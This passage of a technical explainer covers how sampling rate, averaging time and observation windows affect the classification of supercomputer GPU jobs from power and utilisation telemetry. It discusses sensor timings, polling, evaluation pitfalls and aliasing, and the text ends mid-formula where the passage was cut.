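# How sampling rate and observation time affect the classification of supercomputer jobs from telemetry

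## The classification task and its time settings

A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, or nodes, that share a network and a file system. Most recent machines do the bulk of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations in parallel. To run a program, users usually send a request to a scheduler, software that assigns nodes and chips and starts the program when its turn comes. A job is one run of one program on its assigned chips. It may occupy a single GPU for a few minutes or thousands of GPUs for weeks.

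While a job runs, the hardware and system software report telemetry, which consists of readings such as power draw, memory use and chip temperature. These readings do not contain the program's code or data, but different programs load a chip in different ways, and a classifier (a statistical model fitted to examples with known answers) can use those differences to infer what kind of job is running. Operators want this information to find wasted capacity and policy breaches. Some recent work is also aimed at checking compliance with rules on training large AI models. How well the inference works depends in part on how often the readings come, how much time each reading covers and how long the classifier can observe the job.

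### From the sensor to the label

*The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) made public the logs of TX-Gaia, a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When the scheduler starts a job on a GPU, a script launches nvidia-smi, a monitoring tool from the chip maker NVIDIA, which queries the GPU every 100 milliseconds. Each query returns several quantities, including the power draw in watts and the memory in use. The node writes the readings to a file on its own disk to avoid burdening the shared file system. When the job ends, a second script stops the tool, and the file moves to central storage.

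On TX-Gaia, recording starts and stops with the job, so every file belongs to a known job. On other systems, analysts have to match the telemetry to separate job records afterwards. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) describes this matching for the supercomputer Polaris, where GPU telemetry arrives as one row per node every five seconds and the scheduler keeps its own log. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) expands each job's start and end times into one row per minute and joins those rows to the telemetry timestamps. With one-minute rows, a job's boundary can be wrong by most of a minute. This error hardly matters for a day-long job, but it could spoil a 60-second sample from the beginning of a job.

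In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) cut a sample of about 60 seconds from each recording in the MIT data. For one GPU, this gives a table with 540 rows, one per reading, and seven columns: power draw, used memory, free memory, two temperatures and two utilisation percentages. One of their methods reduces the table to seven variances, which measure how much each column varies, and 21 covariances, which measure how closely each pair of columns varies together. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, uses these 28 numbers to predict which of 26 neural networks the job was running. The forest is trained on jobs that the MIT group ran on the cluster and labelled by hand.

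### Four time settings

This example involves several durations, and a phrase like "one-minute data" could refer to nearly any of them, so four settings need separate names.

The averaging time is the period that a single reading summarises. The sensor may average internally, and software may average again before storing the data. According to Samsi and colleagues, Google's public cluster traces are based on processor readings taken every second, but the released files contain only summary statistics over five-minute intervals. The averaging time of those files is therefore 300 seconds.

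The sampling interval, Δt, is the time from one reading to the next. Its inverse is the sampling rate, f<sub>s</sub>, in hertz (Hz), so that a reading every 100 milliseconds corresponds to 10 Hz. In stored logs the sampling interval often equals the averaging time, but nothing forces them to agree. Consider a meter that reports once a minute. If it reports the power at that instant, it will probably miss a ten-second spike altogether. If it reports the mean of the preceding minute, the spike appears at about a sixth of its height. Both logs have 60 rows per hour. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, keep the two settings apart in their simulation of a power meter for a whole datacentre: they vary the averaging time from zero to 2 seconds and the sampling rate from 20 Hz down to 0.5 Hz. (A real sensor also has a refresh period of its own, and software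 that queries it faster than that only collects repeats.)

The observation window is the stretch of telemetry from which the classifier makes one decision. A window of T seconds with a reading every Δt seconds holds

N = T/Δt = f<sub>s</sub>T

readings. The number N alone therefore reveals very little. Sixty readings can be one minute of telemetry at 1 Hz, or one hour of minute averages. Both would fit the same classifier, since the input has the same shape. But the one-minute window follows the chip from second to second and may cover nothing except the loading of data, whereas the hour of averages covers far more of the job and has lost everything that happened within each minute. Long windows can also be nearly empty: *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of early warnings of hardware faults, uses 60-minute windows with a median of 600 seconds between readings, which comes to six readings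 per signal.

The formula gives a nominal number of readings. At one reading every 100 milliseconds, a 60-second window should hold 600 readings, but the MIT windows hold 540. Either the readings came about every 110 milliseconds on average, or the windows lasted 54 seconds. Tang and colleagues give the length as "approximately 60 seconds", which is consistent with both explanations.

Some studies choose N first, and the durations depend on it. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used the same MIT recordings. In one set of experiments they took 100 or 1,000 consecutive readings, nominally 10 or 100 seconds. In another they divided the entire job into 100 or 1,000 slices and kept only the mean or the standard deviation of each slice. The averaging time then depends on the job's length. With 100 slices, it is 36 seconds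 for a one-hour job and six minutes for a ten-hour job, although the classifier receives 100 numbers per sensor in both cases.

The last setting is the number of windows used for one decision. A classifier can label each window separately, or a further rule can combine the results from many windows into one label for the job. Kimpson and colleagues do both. They score 300-second windows and also combine the 288 scores from a full day. When windows overlap, the total observation time is shorter than the sum of their lengths. K windows of T seconds that start every s seconds span (K − 1)s + T seconds. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds for its main results. Ten consecutive windows therefore cover 165 seconds of the job, instead of the 300 seconds that ten non-overlapping windows would cover.

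### Accuracy, macro-F1 and detection rate

Accuracy is the share of windows that the classifier labels correctly. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on the mix of jobs in the test data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses recordings of the current that a single GPU draws through its auxiliary power cable. Its main collection has 930 recordings, of which 510 show language model training, 170 show inference (the use of a finished model) and 250 show other computation. A classifier that labeled every recording "training" would reach an accuracy of 54.8%.

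Macro-averaged F1 corrects for this. For each class, precision is the share of windows given that label that actually belong to the class, and recall is the share of windows in the class that the classifier labels correctly. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 values, with every class weighted equally regardless of size. The program that labels every window "training" has an F1 of about 0.71 on training and zero on the other two classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.24.

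Of the 3,430 labelled jobs in the MIT data, 1,431 belong to the U-Net family of image networks, and four families of graph networks have a total of 131. If accuracy is the share of jobs classified correctly, a classifier that misclassified every graph network job would lose less than four percentage points.

A detector that looks for one particular activity usually produces a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the activity but also causes more false alarms, so Kimpson and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate in advance. They run the detector on simulated power traces in which inference replaces the large training run, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those traces exceed. The detection rate is then the share of traces with the training run that score above the threshold. Unlike accuracy, this rate does not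 change with the proportion of training in the test data. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often the detector makes a decision. One decision every five minutes would produce roughly three false alarms a day at a facility with no large training run.

### Related series and the grouped split

All of these measures are computed on test data that was not used to train the classifier, but how researchers split the data can still inflate them. One job produces many series. For example, a job on eight GPUs yields eight recordings of the same program over the same minutes, and in ordinary parallel training the GPUs do nearly the same work at the same time. Cutting a long recording into windows creates more related series. If some of these are in the training data and others are in the test data, the classifier can score well by matching a test series to its near-copy, and the score is then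 a poor guide to performance on a new job.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this group leakage. In its medical example, overlapping segments of one brain recording are split at random between training and test sets, but they all keep a spectral signature specific to the person. GPU readings can have similar signatures, since the memory in use often stays at a level that depends on the settings of one run, and a chip's temperature depends partly on its location and how the room is cooled. Overlap makes the leakage worse, because two neighbouring 30-second windows with a 15-second step share half their readings.

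The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all series from one run, job or model together in either the training set or the test set. Rahman and Tajdari group windows by run. They use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Gargiulo and Kulp group by model, so their classifier has to recognise the training of a language model that is absent from its own training data, which is harder than recognising a new run of a program already in that data.

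The right grouping depends on the intended use. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), a review of a standard archive of time-series datasets, distinguishes recognising a class in unseen subjects from re-identifying a known subject. Only the first calls for a split by subject. In the MIT task the networks are the classes, so holding out whole networks would test the model on classes missing from its training data. The natural group is therefore the job.

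The published MIT figures probably do not come from data split by job. Weiss and colleagues obtained 19,481 GPU series from the 3,430 jobs, almost six per job, and divided them with a stratified shuffle, which preserves class proportions. They mention no grouping by job. If the shuffle ignored jobs, a test series from a two-GPU job had an 80% chance that the job's other series was in the training data. For a job with six series, the chance that at least one of the other five was in the training data exceeds 99.9%. Tang and colleagues likewise describe their released files as an 80/20 split of series, where all GPU series from a job share a label.

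Without a rerun, it is hard to say how much this adds to the scores. Evidence from other fields suggests the effect can be large. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) cites work on wind-speed forecasts with a 20.5% accuracy gap between a suitable and an unsuitable validation design. In one dataset in the archive review, 67 of the 180 test series were exact copies of training series.

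### Comparing studies with different tasks

Results from different studies do not belong on a single curve of accuracy against sampling rate, because the studies set different problems. Tang and colleagues ask which of 26 neural networks a job is training. Rahman and Tajdari ask whether a GPU is training a network or doing something else. Every labelled MIT job is a training job, so all 26 classes would have the same answer to Rahman and Tajdari's question. A classifier that mistakes a network for a slightly deeper version of it makes an error in the MIT task, but would still be correct that the job is training a network.

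The studies also use different instruments. The MIT studies use seven GPU sensors, Rahman and Tajdari use nine signals, Gargiulo and Kulp use one very fast current probe, and Kimpson and colleagues simulate a datacentre meter. A difference in score between two of these studies could come from the task, the sensors, the split or the time settings, and there is no way to tell afterwards how much each contributed. Evidence about a time setting has to come from experiments that change only that setting.

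The table lists the settings of the main studies. "None added" means that the researchers did no averaging beyond whatever the sensor does internally.

| Study | Task | Sampling interval | Averaging time | Observation window | Values per signal | Windows per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 26 neural networks | 0.1 s | none added | about 60 s | 540 | 1 |
| Weiss and colleagues, consecutive readings | same networks | 0.1 s | none added | nominally 10 or 100 s | 100 or 1,000 | 1 |
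| Weiss and colleagues, slices | same networks | 0.1 s before averaging | 1/100 or 1/1,000 of the job | whole job | 100 or 1,000 | 1 |
| Rahman and Tajdari | training or anything else | 1 s | none added | 5 to 120 s | 5 to 120 | 1 |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | training, inference or non-AI | 0.1 µs | none added | 5 s | about 50 million | 1 |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated) | large training run or inference | 0.05 s, varied up to 2 s | 0, varied up to 2 s | 300 s | 6,000 at 0.05 s | 1, or up to 288 in a day |

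## How sensors and logging software limit the sampling rate

A power reading goes through several stages before it reaches a log. A sensor on the circuit board measures the current. Firmware, the software built into the device, averages the measurements and puts the result in a register, which is memory that holds the latest value. Monitoring software copies that value, adds a timestamp and sends it to a database. Each stage runs at its own rate, so a log with ten rows per second may contain far fewer than ten new measurements per second.

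### From the sensor to the register

NVIDIA boards measure current from the voltage across a resistor of known value. This loses little time resolution, although the hardware can smooth the signal before it reaches any sensor. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), a study of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, found that the true power of some cards took several hundred milliseconds to climb after a load began. The resistance also varies from card to card, which causes errors in the measured power. Most of the cards that the study compared with an external meter gave readings within about 5% of the true power, which is up to 35 watts at 700 watts. The error is nearly constant for a given card, so it hardly affects the shape of a power trace, but it gives each card a slightly different scale, which a classifier could mistake for a property of the job.

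The sensor's firmware averages the signal and refreshes the register that software reads at fixed intervals. If the averaging time is longer than the refresh period, successive values overlap. If it is shorter, some of the job goes unmeasured. With a refresh every 100 milliseconds, software can obtain at most ten new values per second, which can represent oscillations only up to 5 Hz.

NVIDIA's documentation gives few of these timings, so *Part-time Power Measurements* inferred them from experiments. To find the refresh period, the study ran a program that switched the GPU between high and low load every few milliseconds, queried the power rapidly and measured how long each value lasted. The median refresh period was 20 milliseconds on a V100, a datacentre chip from 2017, and 101 milliseconds on its successor, the A100.

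To find the averaging time, the study used a load whose cycle was about as long as the refresh period. A sensor that averages over the whole period should then give a constant reading halfway between high and low power, and the sensor on the RTX 3090, a consumer card, did. The A100's readings rose and fell instead, so its sensor must have been averaging over only part of each period. The study then computed moving averages of different lengths from the real power trace and found that a 25-millisecond average best reproduced the A100's readings. Power drawn during the other 75 milliseconds of each period did not affect the reading.

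The table gives the results by chip generation. The last column assumes that software collects every refresh.

| NVIDIA chips | Reading | Refresh period | Averaging time | Share of run time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler, Maxwell | power draw | 15 or 100 ms | no fixed span; slow response | not determined |
| Pascal, Volta (including V100) | power draw | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| Turing | power draw | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
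| A100 | power draw | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| Other Ampere chips, Ada Lovelace | instantaneous | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| Other Ampere chips, Ada Lovelace | average | 100 ms | 1 s | 100% |
| H100 | instantaneous | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100 | average | 100 ms | 1 s | probably 25% |
| GH200, GPU part | instantaneous | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |

The claim about the H100 average is qualified with "probably" because it is an inference. *Part-time Power Measurements* describes the average reading as a one-second running mean of the instantaneous reading. If that holds on the H100, the average combines ten 25-millisecond measurements and misses the same three quarters of the run time.

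The same field name can also refer to different averaging times. On most Ampere and Ada cards, the ordinary "power draw" field was a one-second average before driver version 530, a 100-millisecond average in that version, and a one-second average again afterwards, when NVIDIA added the instantaneous reading as a separate option. A classifier trained on logs from one driver could therefore receive differently smoothed data after a routine update. This could matter a great deal for large training runs, which often complete about one iteration per second, because a one-second average almost completely flattens a one-second cycle.

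NVIDIA's current nvidia-smi manual defines the average power reading as the whole board's average draw over the last second, and lists it for Ampere and later chips except the GA100, which is used in the A100. It defines the instantaneous reading only as the last measured power draw. For newer datacentre products, it also lists separate readings for the GPU's memory and for the module, which can include a CPU. *Part-time Power Measurements* found that on the GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU, the instantaneous reading supposedly for the GPU alone rose when only the CPU was busy. The study predates NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and timings lengthened between some earlier generations and shortened between others, so the H100 figures are a poor basis for estimating Blackwell's.

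### Effects of partial coverage

Missing 75% of each refresh period causes little error when power is steady or changes slowly compared with that period. The error is largest when the program repeats in step with the sensor. On the A100, *Part-time Power Measurements* ran a load with a 100-millisecond cycle and compared the sensor's energy estimate with the true value. The standard deviation of the error reached 30%, because the 25-millisecond measurement could fall on the high part of the cycle in one trial and on the low part in the next. The sensor's timing starts when the machine boots and users cannot change it, so two runs of the same program can produce different power traces.

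Researchers who measure their own programs can work around this. The study inserted 25-millisecond pauses into the A100 load so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle, which brought the standard deviation below 5%. *Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing the energy use of model training, repeats each short piece of work for five seconds because the sensor produces a reading only about every 100 milliseconds. Neither method works for classifying another user's job, because the observer cannot pause the program or run it again.

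AMD's chips have similar limits. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) switched MI250X and MI300A chips between idle and full load and compared AMD's filtered power reading, power calculated from the chip's energy counter, and readings from sensors that the computer maker Cray places outside the chip. The filtered reading took a few seconds to register the full change, while the Cray sensors refreshed every 100 milliseconds. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an external measuring device, cites earlier work that sampled the MI250X every 10 milliseconds without establishing the sensor's lower limit.

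Other signals have their own timings. GPU utilisation, for instance, is the percentage of the last sample period that the chip spent running at least one piece of work. This period lasts from a sixth of a second to one second, depending on the product, according to *Question about GPU Utilization in nvidia-smi output*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum that quotes the company's documentation. A row with seven GPU readings and a single timestamp may therefore cover several different periods.

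### Polling faster than the sensor refreshes

Monitoring software usually polls, meaning that it reads the current value at intervals. If it reads the register again before the register has refreshed, it gets the same value. *Maximum Sampling Rate of GPU Power Measurement using NVML*, another forum post, reports 274,394 readings in 100 seconds from querying a K40m in a loop. *Part-time Power Measurements* found a refresh period of 15 milliseconds on the K40. At that rate, the register would have changed about 6,700 times, and each value would have appeared roughly 41 times in the data.

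Repeated readings can mislead a classifier even though each one is genuine. They turn a smooth curve into a staircase, which adds high frequencies that the chip never produced. They also make most differences between neighbouring readings zero, and a window contains less information than its number of rows suggests. Some standard settings cause these repeats. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* tells users of the benchmarking tool GenAI-Perf to collect data every 33 milliseconds. On a chip that refreshes its power reading every 100 milliseconds, this setting records each value about three times.

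Polling a sensor less often than it refreshes discards some of its values. This happened even in the MIT recordings, which are among the most finely sampled public recordings of supercomputer jobs. They come from TX-Gaia, whose V100 chips have a power sensor that refreshes every 20 milliseconds, and each value is an average over 10 milliseconds. The nominal polling interval was 100 milliseconds, so the log kept about one value in five, and its power readings cover about a tenth of the run time.

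### Irregular polling and the spectrum

Software can also poll less often than its settings specify. According to NVIDIA's manual, nvidia-smi sleeps between queries. If it sleeps for the full interval each time, the query time adds to the gap between readings. This may explain the missing readings in the MIT windows, since a query time of 11 milliseconds would leave about 540 readings in a minute.

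A log from Omnistat, AMD's open-source monitoring tool, shows the same pattern more clearly. *Omnistat* (Polo, Schulz and Lowery, 2026) reports a run with the sampling interval set to 100 milliseconds. The run lasted 10.65 minutes and produced 6,234 samples, or one every 102.5 milliseconds. Each sample took 2.4 milliseconds to collect, close to the 2.5-millisecond difference between the set and actual intervals.

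A constant excess in the interval between readings is harmless if the log contains the true times. If an analyst ignores those times and assumes the nominal interval, every frequency shifts upward. In the MIT case, readings 111 milliseconds apart would be treated as 100 milliseconds apart, so a training run with one iteration per second would show a peak at 1.11 Hz instead of 1 Hz.

Random timing errors spread some of a spectral peak's energy across other frequencies as noise, rather than shifting the peak. For an oscillation of frequency f, an error of ε seconds puts a reading 360 × f × ε degrees away from its expected point in the cycle. An error of 10 milliseconds amounts to 3.6 degrees at 1 Hz and 14.4 degrees at 4 Hz, so timing errors distort fast oscillations more than slow ones. An analyst with accurate timestamps can avoid most of this distortion by fitting oscillations at the recorded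 times instead of assuming equal steps.

The timestamp may also be wrong, because polling software normally records when it read the register, not when the sensor took the measurement. With a 100-millisecond refresh period, the value may be up to 100 milliseconds old. A constant delay would leave the peaks in place, but the delay usually drifts. If software polls exactly every 100 milliseconds and the register refreshes every 101, as on the A100, the value's age changes slightly at each poll, and about every ten seconds one value appears twice. Even perfectly regular polling can therefore add a slow, artificial rhythm to the data. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* found that the sensor's measurement times on AMD's chips were also slightly uneven.

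Monitoring software can avoid the effects of irregular polling by reading samples that the driver has stored. NVIDIA's *Device Queries* describes a function for this in the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the programming interface that nvidia-smi uses. The driver keeps a buffer of recent power, utilisation and clock samples, each with a timestamp, and software can retrieve all those recorded since its previous request. A late request delays the data but does not change the spacing of the samples, provided that the buffer has not overwritten any. According to the documentation, this method gives higher-frequency data with less polling overhead.

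### Instantaneous readings, averages and energy counters

A log can record power as an instantaneous reading, an average over a short window, or an average over the whole interval between readings. Suppose a GPU draws 400 watts for the first 15 seconds of every minute and 100 watts for the other 45. An instantaneous reading taken once a minute will be either 400 or 100 watts. A one-second average gives nearly the same result because it covers only the second before the query. Neither gives the mean over the minute, which is 175 watts. If the polls stay synchronized with the job, every reading in a day could be 100 watts.

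An energy counter solves this problem. It works like a household electricity meter and adds up the energy used since some starting point, so its value at time t is

E(t) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>t</sup> P(τ) dτ,

where P is the power. Software reads the counter at t₁ and t₂, and the mean power in between is

P̄ = [E(t₂) − E(t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁).

In the example, the counter rises by 400 × 15 + 100 × 45 = 10,500 joules per minute, and dividing by 60 seconds gives a mean of 175 watts. This mean is exact for any interval because the counter adds up all the energy used within it. If one poll is missed, the next difference still gives the correct mean over two minutes.

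In practice, two conditions limit this exactness. The counter can only add up what the sensor measures, so if it relies on the A100's 25-millisecond measurements, the mean leaves out the power drawn between them. The counter also updates only periodically. If it updates every 100 milliseconds, a stale value at one end of the interval can cause an error of about 10% over one second of steady load, but less than 0.2% over a minute. The function in AMD's *Power Queries* reduces this second problem by returning the count with its resolution and a timestamp, so software can divide by the time between the counter's own updates.

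*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) measures the energy that language models use to answer requests. Its main results come from differences between readings of NVIDIA's energy counter. It also polls the one-second average power every 50 milliseconds, but only as a smoothed check. Each one-second window overlaps the previous one by 95%, so polling this often cannot recover short bursts that the averaging smooths out.

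In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) read the counter much less often, once a minute. They collected four weeks of data from 52 nodes, each with four H100 chips, on CLAIX-2023, a cluster at RWTH Aachen University. Such a log gives an accurate mean for each minute but doesn't show how the readings varied within it. A classifier could use the log to compare average loads, but not to detect iterations that repeat every second.

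A single row of telemetry can also mix averaged and instantaneous measurements. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines chip activity, which the hardware averages over the collection interval, with clock speed, which it samples at one instant. During a single continuous matrix multiplication on an H100, the clock speed varied between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz. To test how much this matters, the study recorded a Blackwell GB200 every second for 3,000 seconds and then kept only one reading in 30. The uncertainty in its efficiency estimate stayed below 0.22 percentage points because there were still about 100 clock readings to average. A 60-second observation window would contain only two readings at that 30-second interval.

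### Intervals in production logs

Most operators record telemetry far less often than the sensors allow. The table lists the intervals that systems and tools use and the number of readings each interval gives in a one-minute window.

| System or tool | Interval | Readings per minute |
|---|---|---|
| TX-Gaia, one nvidia-smi process per GPU job | 0.1 s (nominal) | about 540 |
| Omnistat, example for a single job | 1 s | 60 |
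| Polaris | 5 s | 12 |
| Perlmutter | 10 s | 6 |
| DCGM Exporter, default setting | 30 s | 2 |
| CLAIX-2023 | 60 s | 1 |
| Omnistat, example for a whole system | 60 s | 1 |

NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which Polaris and Perlmutter both use, collects readings from many GPUs. The DCGM exporter passes these readings to a database. Its default interval is 30 seconds, which NVIDIA describes as too infrequent for detailed performance measurements.

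The faster logs in the table come from tools that run only during a job, and the slower ones come from services that monitor the whole machine continuously. Omnistat has a mode for each. Users turn on the faster mode by adding commands to their own job scripts, so it is of limited use to an operator who wants to classify every job. TX-Gaia's logging is automatic, so it doesn't depend on users in this way.

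Polaris polls its A100 GPUs every five seconds. If DCGM passes on the A100's ordinary power reading, each value describes 25 milliseconds of each five-second interval, or 0.5% of the run time. A one-minute window has 12 values, which together cover 0.3 seconds. Over several hours, thousands of values should give a good estimate of mean power, unless the job's power use varies in step with the polling. The 12 values from the first minute are a much weaker basis for recognising a job.

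Analysts can still lose time resolution after polling, when they condense the records. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* reduces the five-second rows to summaries of each job, such as the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, which don't preserve the order of events. Sending readings to storage need not coarsen them. On Polaris, DCGM's readings go through the machine's management software and a message system called Kafka before they reach a permanent database. Omnistat sends single-job data in batches every five minutes but keeps the individual readings.

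Timing can also go wrong when one program reads from another. The Lightweight Distributed Metric Service, a monitoring system for supercomputers, can take readings from DCGM, which has its own update interval. OVIS-HPC's *ldms sampler dcgm sampler* warns that the behaviour is undetermined unless both use the same interval. If a database collects data every 10 seconds from an exporter that updates every 30, it will record each value three times, as happens when a sensor is polled faster than it updates.

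### The cost of polling

Each query takes processor time on the node that runs the job. In the Omnistat log, each sample took 2.4 milliseconds and samples were about 102.5 milliseconds apart, so the collector used 2.3% of one processor core's time if it was busy throughout each sample. That share would fall to about 0.24% at one sample per second and 0.004% at one per minute. A modern node has dozens of cores, so the share of the whole machine is much smaller. At a 10-millisecond interval, however, the collector would be working about a quarter of the time.

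A job may slow down by more or less than these percentages. Monitoring may not slow a program that leaves some cores idle, but if a program uses every core and its nodes regularly wait for each other, a short interruption on one node can delay all the others. Polo and colleagues tested this demanding case with Linpack, a standard benchmark that solves large systems of equations, on 256 GPUs and all the processor cores of their nodes. They aim for an overhead below 1% and generally recommend a sampling interval of 0.1 seconds or longer.

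The polling method also affects the overhead. Running nvidia-smi afresh for every reading means launching a program and parsing its text output each time. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* avoids this by calling NVML directly. TX-Gaia's long-running process starts only once per job.

On chips that refresh their power reading every 100 milliseconds, a classifier loses almost no power data at Omnistat's recommended minimum sampling interval, because faster polling would mostly collect repeated values. The V100, however, updates its power register every 20 milliseconds, so a logger would need about 50 queries per second to catch every value. At Omnistat's 2.4 milliseconds per sample, those queries would occupy 12% of a CPU core.

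## What slower sampling and longer averaging remove

How much a log loses at a given sampling interval depends on how quickly the job changes. A running job produces signals on timescales from less than a millisecond to several months. Production logs use intervals from a tenth of a second to a minute, in the middle of this range, so every log captures some signals and misses others.

### Timescales in a running job

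The shortest traces come from kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another, such as a single matrix multiplication. *FinGraV* (2024), which presents a method for measuring GPU power in fine detail, found that AI kernels on AMD's MI300X last from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds. A logger that records power every millisecond gets at most one reading from the shortest of them. A meter for a whole building can't resolve them at any sampling rate, because the GPU's power supply smooths the current it takes from the building. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but after this smoothing, the fastest changes at the facility level take roughly 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

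The training iteration is the level above the kernels. In each iteration, the forward pass makes predictions on a batch of examples, the backward pass calculates how each parameter should change, and the optimiser update applies those changes. Gargiulo and Kulp found that more than 98% of the spectral power in each of these phases lies below 20 kHz, and that the phases differ most clearly below 200 Hz. Their probe does not respond below 34 Hz, so these figures exclude slower changes. The signal is briefly quiet during the optimiser update, probably because the chip is moving data instead of calculating.

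If memory speed is the limit, the update's length can be roughly estimated from the data it moves. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an update that reads four two-byte numbers per parameter and writes three back moves 112 gigabytes. That takes at least 23 milliseconds on an H200 with a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. Dividing the parameters among many chips leaves each chip less to update and shortens the quiet spell.

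The iteration cadence is slower and, in large runs, much easier to see. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports production measurements from a large training job on NVIDIA H100 chips. The chips run near full power while they compute and can drop almost to idle when they stop to exchange results. These drops occur at least once a second in some jobs and once every tens of seconds in others, depending on the job's scale. In the published trace, most of the spectral energy lies between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

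*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed that trace and found its largest dips about 22 seconds apart, or 0.045 Hz. The two results are compatible, since a job can have small, fast swings between large, slow ones. The slow dips could be the ends of long iterations or pauses that recur after a fixed number of short ones, and power data alone can't show which. Other published ranges vary. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) cites swings of 0.05 to 1 Hz, with a faster ripple of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI datacentres to oscillations near 1 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues draw their simulated cadences from 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, which leaves out the slower jobs that Choukse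 and colleagues describe.

The cadence may also be too faint to use at any sampling rate. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power of a single busy A100 swung by only a few watts around 370 watts, because a chip working alone doesn't have to wait for others. Some operators also flatten the swings to protect the power grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software at Meta that runs dummy calculations on the GPUs during communication, which removed the training pulses on a very large cluster. The chips' power readings from such a cluster would show little of the cadence. Jensen and colleagues propose batteries that would smooth the power between the rack and the grid, so the chip's own sensor would still record the cadence but a building's meter would not.

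Longer interruptions come from checkpoints, when a job saves the model's state to disk, and from restarts and faults. Jensen and colleagues report that these interruptions occur every few minutes. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) at a nominal sampling interval of 100 milliseconds. During each save, the GPUs' power fell to a plateau close to the level of an active GPU with no work. A job may also pause training to evaluate the model on test data. Evaluation uses only forward passes, so the job looks more like inference during that time.

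Memory use and temperature change more slowly. A training job typically allocates most of its memory during start-up and then holds it. A chip takes seconds or minutes to warm up after its load rises because the metal and coolant around it store heat.

| Trace | Usual timescale | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | under 1 ms to a few ms | *FinGraV*, on one type of chip |
| Optimiser update | at least 23 ms | estimate for 8 billion parameters on one H200 |
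| Ripple during computation | 33–200 ms per cycle | Krajacic and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Iteration cadence | under 1 s to tens of seconds per cycle | Choukse and colleagues |
| Largest dips in one production trace | about 22 s apart | Jensen and colleagues |
| Checkpoints, restarts and faults | every few minutes | Jensen and colleagues |
| Evaluation pauses | at intervals the user chooses | typical behaviour |
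| Memory allocation | start-up, then nearly constant | typical behaviour |
| Chip temperature | seconds to minutes after a change in load | typical behaviour |
| Total run time | minutes to months | job records; Kimpson and colleagues for the longest runs |

### The Nyquist frequency and aliasing

A log needs more than two readings per cycle to follow an oscillation. The limit is the Nyquist frequency, which is half the sampling rate:

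f<sub>N</sub> = f<sub>s</sub>/2.

An oscillation above the Nyquist frequency appears in the log as a slower one, an effect called aliasing. For example, a GPU's power might vary smoothly between 300 and 700 watts at 0.8 Hz, or once every 1.25 seconds. A logger that takes an instantaneous reading every second has a Nyquist frequency of 0.5 Hz. If the first reading falls on a peak, the log contains 700, 562, 338, 338, 562 and then 700 watts again. The pattern repeats every five seconds, or at 0.2 Hz.

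The reason is that the GPU completes 0.8 of a cycle between readings. Being 0.8 of a cycle further on looks the same as being 0.2 of a cycle further back. In general, an oscillation of frequency f appears at

f<sub>a</sub> = |f − k f<sub>s</sub>|,

where k is the whole number nearest to f/f<sub>s</sub>. With one reading per second, oscillations at 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8 Hz can all produce the same log, and no later processing can tell them apart from those readings alone. The direction of change can also reverse. If the training run speeds up from 0.8 to 0.9 Hz, the apparent frequency falls from 0.2 to 0.1 Hz.

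An aliased cadence may still be useful to a classifier. A regular five-second pattern differs from random fluctuation, so a classifier trained on logs with the same sampling interval could learn to recognise it. However, the apparent frequency depends on the logger as well as the job. At two readings per second, the same cadence appears correctly at 0.8 Hz, so a classifier trained at one sampling rate could fail at the other.

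Real training swings have sharper edges than this smooth example, which adds harmonics, or oscillations at multiples of the cadence. Krajacic and colleagues model the load as a square wave that is high for a fraction D of each cycle. Harmonic h then has amplitude

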